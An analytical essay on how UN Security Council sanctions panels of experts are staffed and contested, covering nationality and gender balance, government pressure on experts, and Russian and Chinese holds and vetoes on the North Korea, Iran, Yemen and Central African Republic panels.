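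The arms post passed from a Belgian to a French expert. In March 2025 the sanctions committee was still considering the Secretariat's candidate, so the panel began work without an arms expert. The post went to a French national almost six months later, according to *Letter dated 9 September 2025 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2025). It is not public whether this was the original candidate. The change shows at least that a permanent member can gain a panel post to which it had no settled claim.

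### Nationality and gender in the 2025 appointments

The 2025 letters for Libya, South Sudan and Yemen name 15 experts. The table sorts them by the UN's regional groups. China is in the Asia-Pacific group, Russia in the Eastern European group, and France in the Western European group.

| | Libya | South Sudan | Yemen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
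| Western Europe and others | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All experts** | **6** | **4** | **5** | **15** |
| From permanent members | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (20%) |
| Women | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 (40%) |

The percentages are rough because the sample covers only three of the nine remaining panels, with just under a third of all posts. It also leaves out the Monitoring Team on ISIL, Al-Qaida and the Taliban, where the permanent members' share could well be higher because the subject matters to all of them. Some of the 15 experts may since have left. When the Yemen panel's experts joined, for instance, its mandate was due to end in December 2025, though the Council later renewed it for another year (Security Council Report, *S/RES/2801*, 2025).

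Three of the 15 experts (20%) came from permanent members, one on each of the three panels. China, France and Russia had one expert each, and the United Kingdom and the United States had none. Permanent members' nationals therefore did not dominate these panels, whereas on the North Korea panel in 2017 they held five of the eight seats (62.5%). The 20% share is well above the permanent members' share of UN states (5 of 193, or 2.6%) but below their share of the world's population, which is about a quarter.

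Africa had the largest group, with six experts, as one would expect, since two of the three panels deal with African conflicts and the third with a country just across the Red Sea. But not all of the experts came from neighbouring states. The South Sudan panel's only African member was from Ghana, on the other side of the continent.

None of the 15 experts on these three panels came from Latin America or the Caribbean. The region has 33 UN member states, about a sixth of the total, so a proportional share would have been two or three experts. With so few posts, this could be chance. Lewis suggested another reason in 2012, that few Latin Americans outside government worked on arms control and disarmament. That would matter less for posts on finance or armed groups. The absence is still striking because the region's governments had fought for a place sixteen years earlier, in 2009, and accepted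 a promise about another panel.

Women held six of the 15 posts, or 40%, compared with 36% of the experts selected across all panels in 2020. With one fewer woman, the share would have been 33%, so the difference is not evidence of a real change. Women held three of the five posts on the Yemen panel, two of six on Libya and one of four on South Sudan. All three experts from permanent members were men.

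The North Korea panel did worse, with one woman among seven members in 2009 and two among eight in 2017. Informally reserved seats may have made gender balance harder to reach. When the missile expert has to be French and the customs expert has to be Russian, the Secretariat cannot search other countries for women with the right skills and depends on whom those two governments are willing to put forward.

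The Council has also encouraged the Secretary-General to appoint experts on gender and sexual violence, as Kapoor notes. This request concerns expertise, so a panel could meet it without appointing any women, just as it could meet the aim of geographic diversity while keeping a place for every permanent member.

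## Independent experts and the governments they come from

Panel experts must serve as individuals and take no instructions from any government. The UN can withhold some or all of the fee if an expert breaks the terms of the contract, according to UN Office of Human Resources guidelines.

However, the guidelines do not bar officials from serving. On the North Korea panel, where seven states held seats by custom, many experts had spent their careers working for the state whose seat they filled.

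### Diplomats serving as individuals

Eric Penton-Voak, who coordinated the North Korea panel from 2021 to 2023, had worked on foreign and security policy for the British government for 30 years. He had postings in Moscow, Vienna and New York, among others, and joined the panel after leaving government, according to *Eric Penton-Voak*, a profile on 38 North, a website about North Korea. John Everard, the coordinator in 2012, was Britain's ambassador in Pyongyang from 2006 to 2008, according to the editor's note to his *The Panel of Experts on North Korea is dead*. A former ambassador has knowledge of North Korea that few other candidates could have, but has also spent years arguing the British government's case.

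The American place sometimes went to people from outside government. George Lopez, who has studied economic sanctions for more than 30 years, served in 2010–2011 and again in 2022–2023. Yet in a United States Institute of Peace interview, *With Russia's U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?*, he called his post "the U.S. seat".

Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt served on the UN's North Korea panel from 2015 to 2019. She told Wit (2024), in *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, that governments often pressed panel members to follow national positions. Members lent to the panel by their governments were "understandably" more susceptible, she said. The US government had not lent her, and she thought this gave her more freedom. She tried to leave all governments "equally unhappy" with the panel's findings.

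By her account, the panel became less independent around 2019. The United States tried to place on the panel someone who had represented it on the North Korea sanctions committee. China then replaced its expert, who came from a part of the government that did not answer to the foreign ministry, with an official who reported directly to the ministry. Other countries followed. Most complaints about the panel concern China and Russia, but she, an American member, traced the change to an American move.

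### The argument for national balance

If governments are going to press their nationals anyway, a panel could include nationals of rival states and let them offset one another. The argument for doing so has three premises:

- A government is more likely to trust findings that its own national helped to make, because that person saw the evidence and could object to it.
- Nationals of rival states check one another. A claim that suits Washington has to get past the Chinese and Russian experts, and a claim that suits Moscow has to get past the American, British and French ones.
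- Findings that survive this treatment carry more weight than those of a panel drawn from one side.

The argument does not require every expert to be impartial. A judge can learn the truth from hearing opposing lawyers, who are not impartial either. But a sanctions panel has no judge, and the experts who argue over the evidence must also agree on the text of the report.

### Do governments trust a panel that includes their nationals?

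There is some evidence that governments have accepted panel experts as independent. According to the United Nations, the American representative told the Security Council in March 2024 that it had renewed the North Korea panel unanimously for 14 years. Green, Gowan and Ungar (2024) wrote in *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* that most states accepted the panel's reports as impartial and reliable. China and Russia both voted to renew the panel in 2022 and 2023, when their relations with the Council's Western members were already very bad.

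A vote to renew a panel shows only that a government tolerates it. China and Russia may have tolerated this one partly because their nationals could influence what it published.

Having a Chinese expert on the panel did not make Beijing accept a finding that involved China. In May 2011 the panel reported that North Korea and Iran were suspected of exchanging banned missile parts on scheduled flights through a "neighboring third country", which diplomats said was China. The Chinese expert refused to sign the report, delaying its delivery to Council members by several days, according to a New York Times story quoted by China Digital Times. A senior diplomat told the newspaper that the expert refused "under pressure from Beijing".

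*China Downplays Report on Illegal North Korean Missile Shipments* (Simpson, 2011) also reported the refusal. Both accounts rely on unnamed diplomats, so they may not be independent of each other. China's foreign ministry said publicly that the report did not represent the position of the Council or the sanctions committee, according to DefenceTalk. That was true of every panel report, and it allowed China to dismiss the finding without discussing the flights.

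China and Russia had places on the DPRK panel but did not help with its investigations. In 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024), Penton-Voak agreed with Russia that the panel relied on Western information. But he wrote that the panel had corroborated this information and had repeatedly asked Russia and China for their own, which neither ever offered.

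Nationality balance also made some governments less willing to help. Many of the panel's investigations began with intelligence that a government had supplied after removing sensitive details. According to Penton-Voak, these governments shared less in later years because Russian and Chinese experts kept the panel from using the best intelligence. Reserving a seat for one government may therefore make its rivals more reluctant to share intelligence, even if it reassures that government.

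### Do rival nationals check one another?

Penton-Voak complained mainly about the consensus rule. The panel could publish nothing unless all its experts agreed, which he thought produced a "tyranny of the minority". He thought that most of the experts rose above national interests, but that the Russian and Chinese members could block individual investigations and remove or weaken analysis that their governments disliked. He wrote that the Secretariat, which hired and paid the experts, had done nothing to enforce their contractual duty of impartiality. He also objected that members came from "a set group" of states and were mostly diplomats and former senior officials, when the panel needed trained investigators of any nationality.

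He had made much the same case at a briefing in Seoul in August 2023. According to Daum News' *China, Russia obstruct North Korea sanctions reporting*, he said that two colleagues consistently misused the consensus principle and often gave "no justification" for their objections. He said the panel's next report would contain a "wealth of detail" about violations by individuals and companies but omit the larger finding that major states were not implementing the sanctions.

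Penton-Voak had reason to be aggrieved. NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations* reported that he had lost his post that April through a compromise between the Western permanent members and China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian side of the story is also missing. NK News' *How the UN Panel of Experts on the DPRK compares to other* draws on interviews with five former members, but the Chinese and Russian former members declined to take part. One of the five recalled that the panel "got on pretty well" and worked efficiently around the time Panama seized a North Korean arms shipment in 2013, so relations may have worsened later.

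The panel's published reports support part of what Penton-Voak said. The report circulated in September 2021 with the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2021) records two disagreements in its footnotes. The panel concluded that North Korea tested a new type of short-range ballistic missile on 25 March 2021, but two experts said the "nature and technology" of the projectiles was unclear. This mattered because the Council had banned North Korea from launching ballistic missiles. In the other disagreement, six experts wanted a disclaimer that place names taken from outside sources implied no view on the legal status of any territory, and two objected. The dispute was probably about Taiwan, since the report gives addresses there.

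The footnotes do not name the two experts. Green and colleagues wrote that the Chinese expert had added a series of dissenting footnotes to a report that year, which they called highly unusual. The other dissenter may have been the Russian, since Penton-Voak complained about two colleagues, but the report does not confirm this.

Footnotes like these are a better check than a refusal to sign. Readers see the majority's finding and the objection, and can look at the evidence themselves. If the panel deletes a passage, readers do not learn that anyone disagreed.

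Under a consensus rule, an expert who objects can only remove material from a report. This makes false accusations less likely but omissions more likely. A bank that read about a Chinese shipping company in one of the panel's reports could be fairly confident in the finding, because the Chinese expert had been free to object to it. But if the reports never mentioned a company, the bank could not conclude that the company was innocent.

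Objections could also affect what a panel investigated. On the Iran panel, every member had to approve every letter requesting information, so a single expert could keep the panel from gathering the evidence for a finding. Kleine-Ahlbrandt said this rule greatly restricted the panel's investigations. The North Korea panel needed only the coordinator's signature, though Kleine-Ahlbrandt told NK News that this practice later came under pressure too.

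Disagreements could keep more than evidence of violations out of a report. NK News reported from an advance copy, in *UN report betrays infighting over humanitarian impact of North Korea sanctions*, that they could leave one report with no analysis of how sanctions affected ordinary North Koreans. China and Russia have often stressed those effects, so their experts did not necessarily benefit from every deadlock.

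The UN's generic job description for experts requires them to support the final group decision even when they do not fully agree with it. This is little help under a consensus rule, because there is no final decision until every objector agrees.

Penton-Voak wanted the UN to begin breach-of-contract procedures against his two colleagues. The Secretariat would have had trouble proving its case, because an expert who objects without giving reasons gives no evidence that the objection came from a government. Even if it had succeeded, any replacement would have needed clearance from a committee that included China and Russia.

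### What the panel still managed to publish

Even so, the North Korea panel regularly published findings that embarrassed permanent members. The 2021 report with the dissenting footnotes also contained many pages about suspect ships in Chinese waters.

One was the *Diamond 8*, a tanker that the panel had previously linked to fuel deliveries to North Korea. In May 2021 satellite images and tracking data showed it in a bay on China's coast, broadcasting the identity of another ship, the *Chang Shun 8*. When the panel asked China to explain, China replied that the two ships were of different types, so they could hardly transmit as each other, and that neither had entered a Chinese port since 2020.

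The panel printed China's answer and then rebutted it. It wrote that ships were known to broadcast identities that did not match their type or length, and gave examples in an annex. China's point about ports did not settle the matter either, because a tanker can anchor in a bay without entering a port. All eight experts, including the Chinese one, let this exchange go into the report.

In spring 2023 the panel published a short passage and a photograph about rail traffic between Russia and North Korea, which it linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian paramilitary company. Lopez told USIP that this had angered Moscow.

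The panel's last report, in March 2024, went further, with annexes that dealt at length with two merchant ships, the *Angara* and the *Maria*. According to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), member states had told the panel that the *Angara* was a known ammunition carrier, and it had moved hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Dunay in Russia. The panel acknowledged struggling to get solid information about the scale of the arms trade. It also mentioned an allegation that Ukrainian forces had used a North Korean missile system. Green and colleagues took this as an attempt to be even-handed. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal later that month.

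The panel deliberately put the *Angara* in the annexes. Kleine-Ahlbrandt told Wit that reports became shorter and more diluted as governments applied more pressure, but that experts could save some of the material by moving it to an annex. In the 2021 report, the annexes fill about 200 of 261 pages. The UN circulates them without formal editing and only in the language of submission, so a customs officer who reads only French or Arabic could easily miss the most useful evidence.

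Western governments disliked some of the findings too. Kleine-Ahlbrandt led an investigation into SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, which was still serving several North Korean banks under UN sanctions. The panel gave SWIFT a chance to comply, but it did not, and the panel named it in a 2017 report. After wide press coverage, SWIFT cut the banks off. In 2019 she wrote a section on how sanctions obstructed aid groups. By her account, almost every government except the United States praised it. Aid exemptions became noticeably faster after that.

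These two cases count against the idea that experts need rivals to keep them honest. An American pursued the findings that Washington disliked, and she said she was free to do so because she was not on secondment.

The findings about China and Russia are harder to interpret. Their experts may have accepted the evidence, or they may have let some passages through in return for cuts elsewhere. The panel did not publish its drafts, so readers cannot tell which. Either way, the consensus rule did not give China and Russia complete control over what the panel published.

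### Does balance give findings more weight?

Companies acted on the panel's findings more readily than governments did. Penton-Voak wrote that banks, insurers and due diligence departments used the names, ships and account details in the reports to act against sanctions evaders. Many states also used the reports to improve their customs and export controls. Since 2017, the sanctions committee had not acted on any of the panel's recommendations about implementing the sanctions.

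Fewer than 5% of the people and entities mentioned in the panel's reports are under UN sanctions, according to *UN SANCTIONS*, a summary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Not all of them would be expected to be, since a panel may mention a company without accusing it of anything. But the committee includes the same rival governments as the panel did and also works by consensus, and its diplomats did not agree just because the experts had.

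It is also hard to tell how much of the panel's standing came from its balance and how much from its Council mandate. Aaron Arnold, a former panel member, said in RUSI's *Former UN Expert Group* (2024) that a new monitoring body outside the UN would struggle for legitimacy because it would not operate under Council resolutions. Green and colleagues suggested basing such a body in a neutral country with staff from states not allied to the United States, but thought Russia and China would almost certainly still reject it.

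Panels without a full set of reserved seats have also had influence. In 2012, donors suspended aid to Rwanda on the basis of a report that nationals of rival powers had not vouched for line by line. Balanced membership may help a panel survive in a divided Council, but it is not why banks or aid ministries believe a panel's findings.

### An expert who expects to go home

Suppose Marta Kos, the invented missile engineer, works for her country's foreign ministry, which has lent her to a panel for a year. Her country has a stake in the case because its factories trade with the state under sanctions. Nobody at the ministry tries to give her instructions. But she expects to go back when her contract ends, and the ministry will decide whether her next posting is a good one.

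An expert on a sanctions panel may protect her government without being asked to. For example, in her eighth month she might find an invoice showing that a state-owned factory in her home country sold guidance parts to the banned missile programme. No one from her government calls her, but she is thinking about a possible post in Vienna, so she writes in her draft that the parts came from "a company in the region".

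Kos has expertise, since she recognised the parts. She makes the panel more representative because she is a national of a state concerned. She is also independent in the sense that she takes no instructions, and the UN would find it very hard to show that she had broken her contract. But she is not impartial, because she did not name the factory and would have done so if it had been in any other country. If she had named it, she would have had all four qualities, even with the same career and hopes.

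The Secretariat cannot tell in advance which of these two people it is hiring. The UN's terms also give the expert reasons to stay on good terms with the ministry. Her contract carries no expectation of renewal, she can serve for at most five years in a row, and she cannot move straight into a professional UN post afterwards.

Penton-Voak proposed that members of any successor to the North Korea panel should probably agree to stand aside from investigations involving their own countries. Kos would then have to hand the invoice to a colleague, who could name the factory without worrying about a job in Kos's ministry. The panel would lose the help of the member who knew the factory best, and nobody could tell her government that its own expert had helped make the finding.

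## When a state blocks nominees or the whole panel

A sanctions committee member that distrusts an expert, or fears what a panel may find, can reject one candidate or put a hold on the whole slate so that nobody starts work. A permanent member of the Security Council can also veto the resolution that renews the panel's mandate.

States refuse or hold up nominees in private, under the committee's no-objection procedure, so they avoid the General Assembly meeting where a public veto can be criticised. Two weeks after Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the Iran panel in September 2026, the British ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, criticised the vetoes before the Assembly, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force Despite Panel* (2026).

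A veto ends the panel. A hold on the whole slate of experts stops all of them from working, and the panel loses months of work because its mandate keeps running. If a member refuses only one candidate, the other experts can carry on.

### Gregory Johnsen and the Yemen panel

Gregory Johnsen, an American Yemen specialist who served on the Yemen panel, wrote in 2018 that Russia had blocked his reappointment. A few weeks earlier, Russia had clashed with the Council's Western members over the panel's findings.

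The panel had reported that Iran was not complying with the arms embargo on Yemen. On 26 February 2018 the Council voted on a British draft resolution that noted this finding "with particular concern". Britain had already softened the wording and removed a paragraph about further measures, according to Security Council Report's *Yemen* (2018). Russia still vetoed the draft. Eleven members voted for it, Bolivia also voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. The Council then unanimously adopted a Russian draft that renewed the panel without the disputed language.

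Russia accepted the Yemen panel but objected to its finding about Iran and, by Johnsen's account, to one of its members. The timing suggests that Johnsen lost the post because of the finding. But Johnsen had a personal stake in the matter, and Russia, which did not have to give a reason, may have just wanted someone who was not American. Removing Johnsen also could not undo the finding, because the whole panel had made it.

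A state that blocks an expert's appointment can influence the panel's next report. An expert who has seen a colleague blocked and hopes to be reappointed for another year may soften a passage without being asked.

### Russia's holds on African panels in 2021

On 29 September 2021, diplomats told reporters that Russia was refusing to clear the experts for the panels on South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali (Nichols and Saul, Reuters, 2021). Russia was also delaying one replacement on the Somalia panel.

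The previous experts' terms had run out, and the new ones could not start. By then the South Sudan panel had been idle for about three months, the Congo group for two and the Central African Republic panel for one. The Mali experts were due to finish the next day. Diplomats told the Associated Press (2021) that the holds were already delaying investigations in the first three countries.

Often only anonymous diplomats disclose that a state has blocked appointments, but this time Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, confirmed the holds on the record. He said the proposed panels were not geographically balanced and had "a predominance of representatives of Western countries". He also said that some of the experts were not impartial, neutral or independent, and that this affected their results. The diplomats said Russia wanted more Russians on the panels.

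Polyanskiy based his complaint about balance on the UN's own rules, which require the Secretariat to take geography into account, but he gave no figures. Appointing more experts from Africa, Asia or Latin America would have reduced the Western share just as well as appointing more Russians.

Russia had a stake in its complaint about impartiality. Earlier that year, as Nichols and Saul noted, the Central African Republic panel had accused Russian military instructors and government troops of killing indiscriminately, occupying schools and looting on a large scale. The Kremlin said it was a lie that Russian instructors had taken part in killings or robberies.

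A wish to avoid scrutiny could explain the hold on that panel, and perhaps the one on Mali, where Russia was challenging French influence. It is a less obvious explanation for the holds on the South Sudan and Congo panels. Russia may really have wanted more posts there, or it may have blocked several panels at once to strengthen its bargaining position.

The holds ended. Kapoor's June 2024 count includes the panels for South Sudan, Congo and the Central African Republic, and by July 2025 the South Sudan panel had a Russian member. It is unclear whether that appointment was connected to the dispute four years earlier, because Nichols and Saul wrote while the holds were still in force and the committees do not publish bargains over appointments. Mali's panel no longer exists because the sanctions have ended.

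### The Central African Republic and Yemen, 2025–2026

In September 2026 the American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, told the Council that states had delayed or refused expert appointments for Yemen and the Central African Republic. She called this part of a wider effort to stop experts from monitoring sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The public record fully supports her complaint for the Central African Republic but only partly for Yemen.

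The dates for the Central African Republic panel come from Security Council Report's *Central African Republic* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2025 | The Council unanimously renews the panel. Russia then puts a six-month hold on its members |
| 31 January 2026 | The midterm report falls due, with no experts in place to write it |
| February 2026 | The Secretary-General appoints three experts |
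| 2 March 2026 | Two of them start work |
| 6 April 2026 | The third starts work |
| 8 June 2026 | The panel submits a one-page midterm report explaining why it is late |
| 10 June 2026 | The panel presents its final report |
| Late July 2026 | The appointment of a natural resources expert is still under consideration |

Two of the experts had 100 days between starting work and presenting the final report, and the third had 65. They managed to visit the country and meet the June deadline. Their report covered the peace process, the disarmament of about 1,300 combatants and the supply networks linking local armed groups to the war in Sudan. But the midterm report, from which the committee is supposed to learn about problems while the panel still has time to pursue them, arrived two days before the final report and contained no findings.

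Security Council Report does not give Russia's reason for the hold, which allowed Russia to cut the panel's investigation short without voting against it. Russia had voted for the renewal in July 2025, and negotiations on another renewal a year later were apparently smooth. France, which drafts the Council's resolutions on the Central African Republic, proposed to extend everything unchanged, and the country's government agreed. The only proposal that failed was a British one to ask the panel for a report on weapons moving from the country into Sudan.

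The Secretary-General filled the vacant arms post on the Yemen panel only on 9 September 2025, almost ten months after the Council had renewed the panel. The cause of the delay is unclear. *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Moussa and colleagues, 2025) records that the other four experts had sent their report to the committee six days earlier. The arms expert started work on 3 October, the day the committee considered the report.

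One of the main conclusions in the panel's report was that the arms embargo had been "totally ineffective", according to Security Council Report's *Yemen* (2025). The panel reached this conclusion while its arms post was vacant. The conclusion may well have been right, but the vacancy gave any government that disliked it an easy way to question it.

In the appointment letter, Guterres wrote only that he had consulted the committee. A member may have objected to an earlier candidate, or the Secretariat may have struggled to find a qualified arms expert, since they have long been scarce. The letter contains no evidence that Russia or China caused this delay.

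China and Russia objected to measures that might follow from the panel's work. In November 2025 the United States told the Council that the panel's report traced several shipments of dual-use parts, which have both civilian and military uses, to China. China replied that it strictly controlled exports of such parts and that the report contained no accusation that it had violated sanctions. Britain wanted to ban the supply of these parts to the Houthis, the armed movement under embargo, and to authorise inspections of suspect ships. China and Russia opposed both proposals.

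In the final text, the Council instead asked the panel for two extra reports by April 2026, one on the dual-use parts and one on how states could stop suspect ships. Thirteen members voted for it, while China and Russia abstained, arguing that even this request prepared the way for wider sanctions and searches at sea.

The panel was working again by May 2026. The Council voted unanimously to enlarge it that November, in a resolution that also condemned Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia, Xinhua reported. The resolution put the panel's existing size at four, but five experts had been in post in October 2025, so one place may have fallen vacant during 2026. A vacancy would fit Locetta's complaint, but it could also reflect an ordinary resignation. China and Russia, which had abstained on the panel's renewal, voted to enlarge it within a year.

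### The veto that ended the North Korea panel

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel's mandate, which ended on 30 April. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that the panel spread "biased information" and that the West was trying to strangle North Korea with sanctions.

Russia's main demand, however, as Davenport reported, was that the Council renew the sanctions every year, as it already did with the panel. The United States refused, calling the conditions "completely unacceptable". China supported the Russian proposal but abstained on the panel's renewal.

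The demand for annual expiry makes sense because the sanctions on North Korea have no end date. Lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. If they expired annually, Russia could end them by vetoing their renewal. The panel's mandate already expired annually, so the panel was the only part of the arrangement that Russia could remove alone. The committee still exists, and states must still apply the sanctions.

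France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States said instead that Russia had ended the panel to stop it from reporting on Russia's own breaches in obtaining North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. The dispute over end dates may also have mattered, since Russia could have wanted both weaker sanctions and less scrutiny. Different experts probably could not have changed either aim. Russia had also tried to narrow the panel's work at the previous renewal, so its dissatisfaction predated the panel's last report.

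### The Iran panel that never had members

The Iran panel returned in 2025 without needing a new resolution, which a member could have vetoed. Ten years earlier, in resolution 2231, the Council had endorsed a nuclear deal between Iran and a group of major powers and suspended its sanctions. The resolution included a safeguard known as "snapback" (UN News, 2025). If a party to the deal notified the Council of a serious breach, the Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no such resolution passed, the old sanctions came back automatically.

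France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. The Council voted on 19 September and did not extend sanctions relief. The sanctions returned on 27 September, together with the committee and the panel that had once monitored them. Russia and China could have vetoed new sanctions, but they could not veto the snapback because it restored the old ones without a new resolution.

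They maintained that the sanctions had never come back. Russia set out its reasons at a Council meeting on 12 March 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026):

- The three European governments had broken the deal themselves. They had failed to deliver the economic benefits promised to Iran and had kept their own sanctions in place after October 2023, when they should have lifted them. A party that breaks an agreement cannot use its remedies, a principle that lawyers call "clean hands".
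- They had not completed the deal's dispute procedure, which had to come before any referral to the Council. Russia said that their attempt to use it in 2020 had never properly begun.
- Their notice was therefore void, and the September vote had no legal effect. Resolution 2231 expired as planned on 18 October 2025 and ended the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme.
- The Secretariat had acted unlawfully by telling states that the sanctions were back and restoring the committee's website.

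China agreed that the snapback was flawed and that the resolution had expired. It also argued that insisting on the committee's work would deepen divisions and make a political settlement harder to reach.

Britain and France replied that they had followed the procedure in resolution 2231 and that Iran's breaches justified it. In their view, only the paragraphs that suspended the sanctions had expired. France added that the Secretariat and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, both treated the sanctions as restored.

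The Western case is simpler. The snapback clause, as UN News describes it, required that a party give notice and that a resolution to continue the sanctions relief fail, and both happened. Russia's case depends on further conditions, taken from the deal's dispute procedure and from general legal principles. Eleven Council members voted to go ahead with the March meeting, so most of the Council accepted the Western reading or at least acted on it.

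But a majority could not make the committee function. In its first six months it held no meetings and had no chair of its own. It allowed nine exemptions from the asset freeze because nobody objected, although China and Russia wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). When the United States drafted a report on the committee's activities, China and Russia blocked it by objecting.

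The American representative argued that Russia's and China's objections in the committee showed that it existed. The argument is weak because silence counts as consent in a no-objection procedure, so even a government that rejects the committee's authority must object to block a report.

The Secretariat had meanwhile invited applications for the panel and proposed candidates. China and Russia rejected the candidates in April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). France and the United Kingdom called private consultations at the end of the month, where most members apparently repeated their earlier positions.

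Russia and China reasoned that the panel did not legally exist, so nobody could properly serve on it, not even a Russian or Chinese expert. The Secretariat therefore could not solve the problem by proposing different candidates. A week before the renewal vote, Nebenzia told the Council that Russia would not allow the sanctions to return "under any circumstances", The National reported. Britain and Bahrain were still asking for the experts to be appointed.

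On 17 September 2026, nine days before the mandate ran out, the Council voted on a United States proposal to extend it for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Nebenzia told the Council that the draft had no legal basis and that Russia and China had urged the United States not to force a vote. Iran's mission thanked Russia and China.

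Locetta said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. In March the United States had accused Russia of buying Iranian drones and ballistic missiles and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters. A working panel could have investigated those accusations, which gave Russia a reason to block the panel besides its legal case. Either reason would have led Russia to veto, so the vote does not show which mattered more.

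The September veto changed little in practice. Locetta warned that the Council was losing its main source of impartial reporting on breaches, but the restored panel had never had a member who could report anything, because its candidates had been rejected in April. Any committee member can impose a hold, and one that lasts as long as the mandate has the same effect as a veto.

Britain and most other members said the sanctions remained in force. The United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel within the committee and would instead push for a committee chair and an updated sanctions list, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

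By then the dispute had spread to sanctions regimes unrelated to Iran. Council members could not agree on a chair for the Iran committee, which delayed the appointment of chairs for all the Council's committees. By August 2026 the delay was the longest of its kind in the Council's history, according to a statement by elected and incoming members that Massoud reported. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told her that Russia was retaliating for the snapback with China's implicit support.

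### Whether Western governments block experts too

Russia and China are the only governments named in these refusals, holds and vetoes, but Western governments may also have objected to candidates. Kapoor's interviewee who traced most objections to the permanent members did not limit this to two of them. Holds are private, and the public hears of them mainly when a diplomat from another government complains. The 2021 accounts came from unnamed diplomats who told Western news agencies about Russia. Reporters might never have heard about an American or French objection to a Russian candidate.

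Western governments may also need holds less often. Britain drafts the Council's resolutions on Yemen, France drafts those on the Central African Republic, and the United States drafted the failed resolution to renew the Iran panel. A government that writes the mandate can influence what a panel investigates before anyone applies to join it. If the Secretariat's slates leaned towards Western candidates in 2021, as Polyanskiy said, Western governments would also have had less reason to object to them.

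Western members have tried to influence membership in other ways, as in the 2009 bargain over the North Korea panel and the American nomination that Kleine-Ahlbrandt criticised. They wanted to get particular people onto a panel rather than leave it empty, so their actions are not equivalent to a six-month hold. But these actions make it harder to claim that one side respects the selection process and the other abuses it.

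### Whether places on a panel buy acceptance

Russia and China had places on the North Korea panel throughout its existence and on the Iran panel from 2010 to 2015, and both accepted these arrangements for years. Russia's later vetoes did not follow the loss of its place on either panel. By 2024 it was using North Korean weapons in a war, and by 2026 it regarded the sanctions on Iran as void.

Vetoes are the most visible cases, so they could make balanced membership look less useful than it is. The North Korea panel's Russian and Chinese members may have helped it through the renewals of 2022 and 2023. But the Council has also kept renewing most of the panels on African conflicts and Yemen, which have not had a place reserved for each permanent member. Renewal seems to depend more on whether the permanent members still want the sanctions than on whether each has an expert on the panel.

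The 2021 holds are the best evidence that membership can matter. Russia said it objected to the experts' nationalities, but it was willing to let the panels exist, and they eventually resumed work. A government in that position may lift a hold in return for a few posts. Posts matter much less to a government that wants to stop the investigation. Russia gave up its own seat when it vetoed the North Korea panel.

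## The technical subjects that panels cover

A panel usually has only one expert for each subject, so when a government blocks an expert, the panel can be left with no one to cover that subject. The North Korea panel's posts were among the most technical. In *Written Statement*, Griffiths (2019), the panel's coordinator, told a US House subcommittee that the Council had imposed at least 26 separate measures on North Korea, compared with an average of 3.5 for a UN sanctions regime. The panel had eight experts to monitor all 26 or more measures.

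Job notices from early 2024 describe seven of the eight posts. A 2023 United Nations notice, *Other weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms expert*, describes the eighth. Several of the 2024 notices closed in mid-March, days before Russia vetoed the panel's renewal.

| Post | What the expert had to find out | Specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear issues | What the nuclear programme can do and who supplies it | Nuclear fuel and weapons technology |
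| Missile issues and other technologies | What the missiles can do and where parts and training come from | Physics, computer simulation or aerospace engineering |
| Other weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms | What chemical, biological and ordinary weapons the country makes, and who buys its arms | The arms industry, the arms trade and weapons tracing |
| Non-proliferation, procurement and trade | How the country buys weapons parts and sells banned goods | Nuclear and missile technology |
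| Finance and economics | How the money moves | Banking and trade data |
| Maritime issues | Which ships carry banned cargo, and who owns and insures them | Shipping operations |
| Customs and export controls | How goods get past licensing rules and border checks | Customs and export control rules, cargo inspection |
| Non-proliferation and regional security | How politics in the region affects the sanctions | Disarmament and Northeast Asian security |

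### How the specialists reach their findings

North Korea rejected the sanctions and refused to deal with the panel at all, according to Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's former finance expert (38 North, 2019). The nuclear expert therefore had to work out from a distance what the country could build. UN DPPA's *Nuclear issues expert* required someone who could assess the programme, including the plants that make nuclear fuel, enrich uranium and produce plutonium, partly from aerial images.

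The nuclear expert also had to recognise dual-use goods. A chemical works and an enrichment plant may order the same pump, and judging which order is suspicious requires knowledge of both processes. Griffiths described a case in which the panel was investigating people and companies in Asia, already under UN sanctions, that had secretly obtained centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

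The missile expert had to establish how far North Korea's weapons had advanced and who had helped. In its March 2019 report, the panel found that the country was assembling and testing ballistic missiles at civilian sites, including airports, to prevent a "decapitation" strike. After launches in May and July 2019, the panel concluded that North Korea had mastered the production of solid fuel, could fire from several types of mobile launcher and could get past missile defences. The missiles launched were all short-range, but Kleine-Ahlbrandt said that progress with them helped the whole programme.

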